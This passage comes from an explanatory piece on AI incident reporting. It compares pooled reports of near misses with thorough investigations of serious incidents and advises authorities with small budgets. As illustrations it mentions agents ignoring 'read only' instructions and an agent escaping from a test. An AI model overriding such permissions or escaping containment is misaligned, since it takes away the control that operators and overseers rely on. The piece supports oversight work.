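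Aggregation is also the only way to notice faults that look trivial one at a time. If eight companies each see an agent ignore a "read only" instruction once, each may dismiss it as a fluke. Someone who saw all eight reports might find that the agents used the same model version.

| Purpose | What it mainly needs |
|---|---|
| Finding out why an agent escaped from a test | A thorough investigation |
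| Warning the people affected | One prompt report |
| Noticing a small fault shared by many companies | Pooled reports of near misses and minor incidents |
| Finding out whether AI is becoming safer | Consistent counts over several years, and a measure of how much people use AI |
| Testing whether a safeguard or law works | Comparable data from places with and without it |
| Setting insurance premiums | Pooled records of losses |

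The study of breach reporting laws belongs in the fifth row. Researchers could not have produced its estimate by investigating individual breaches. Aggregation works best when events are frequent and similar, such as collisions between birds and aircraft. A study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that American reporting systems captured 91 percent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft, but no one could make such an estimate for AI incidents today.

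An authority with a small budget should therefore spend most of it on investigating serious incidents, and should read little into how many occur each year. It should collect standard facts about near misses and minor incidents from the start, even if there are too few at first for useful statistics. Using the same identifiers and definitions in each investigation would add little cost, and would let the authority later compare the findings with its other records.
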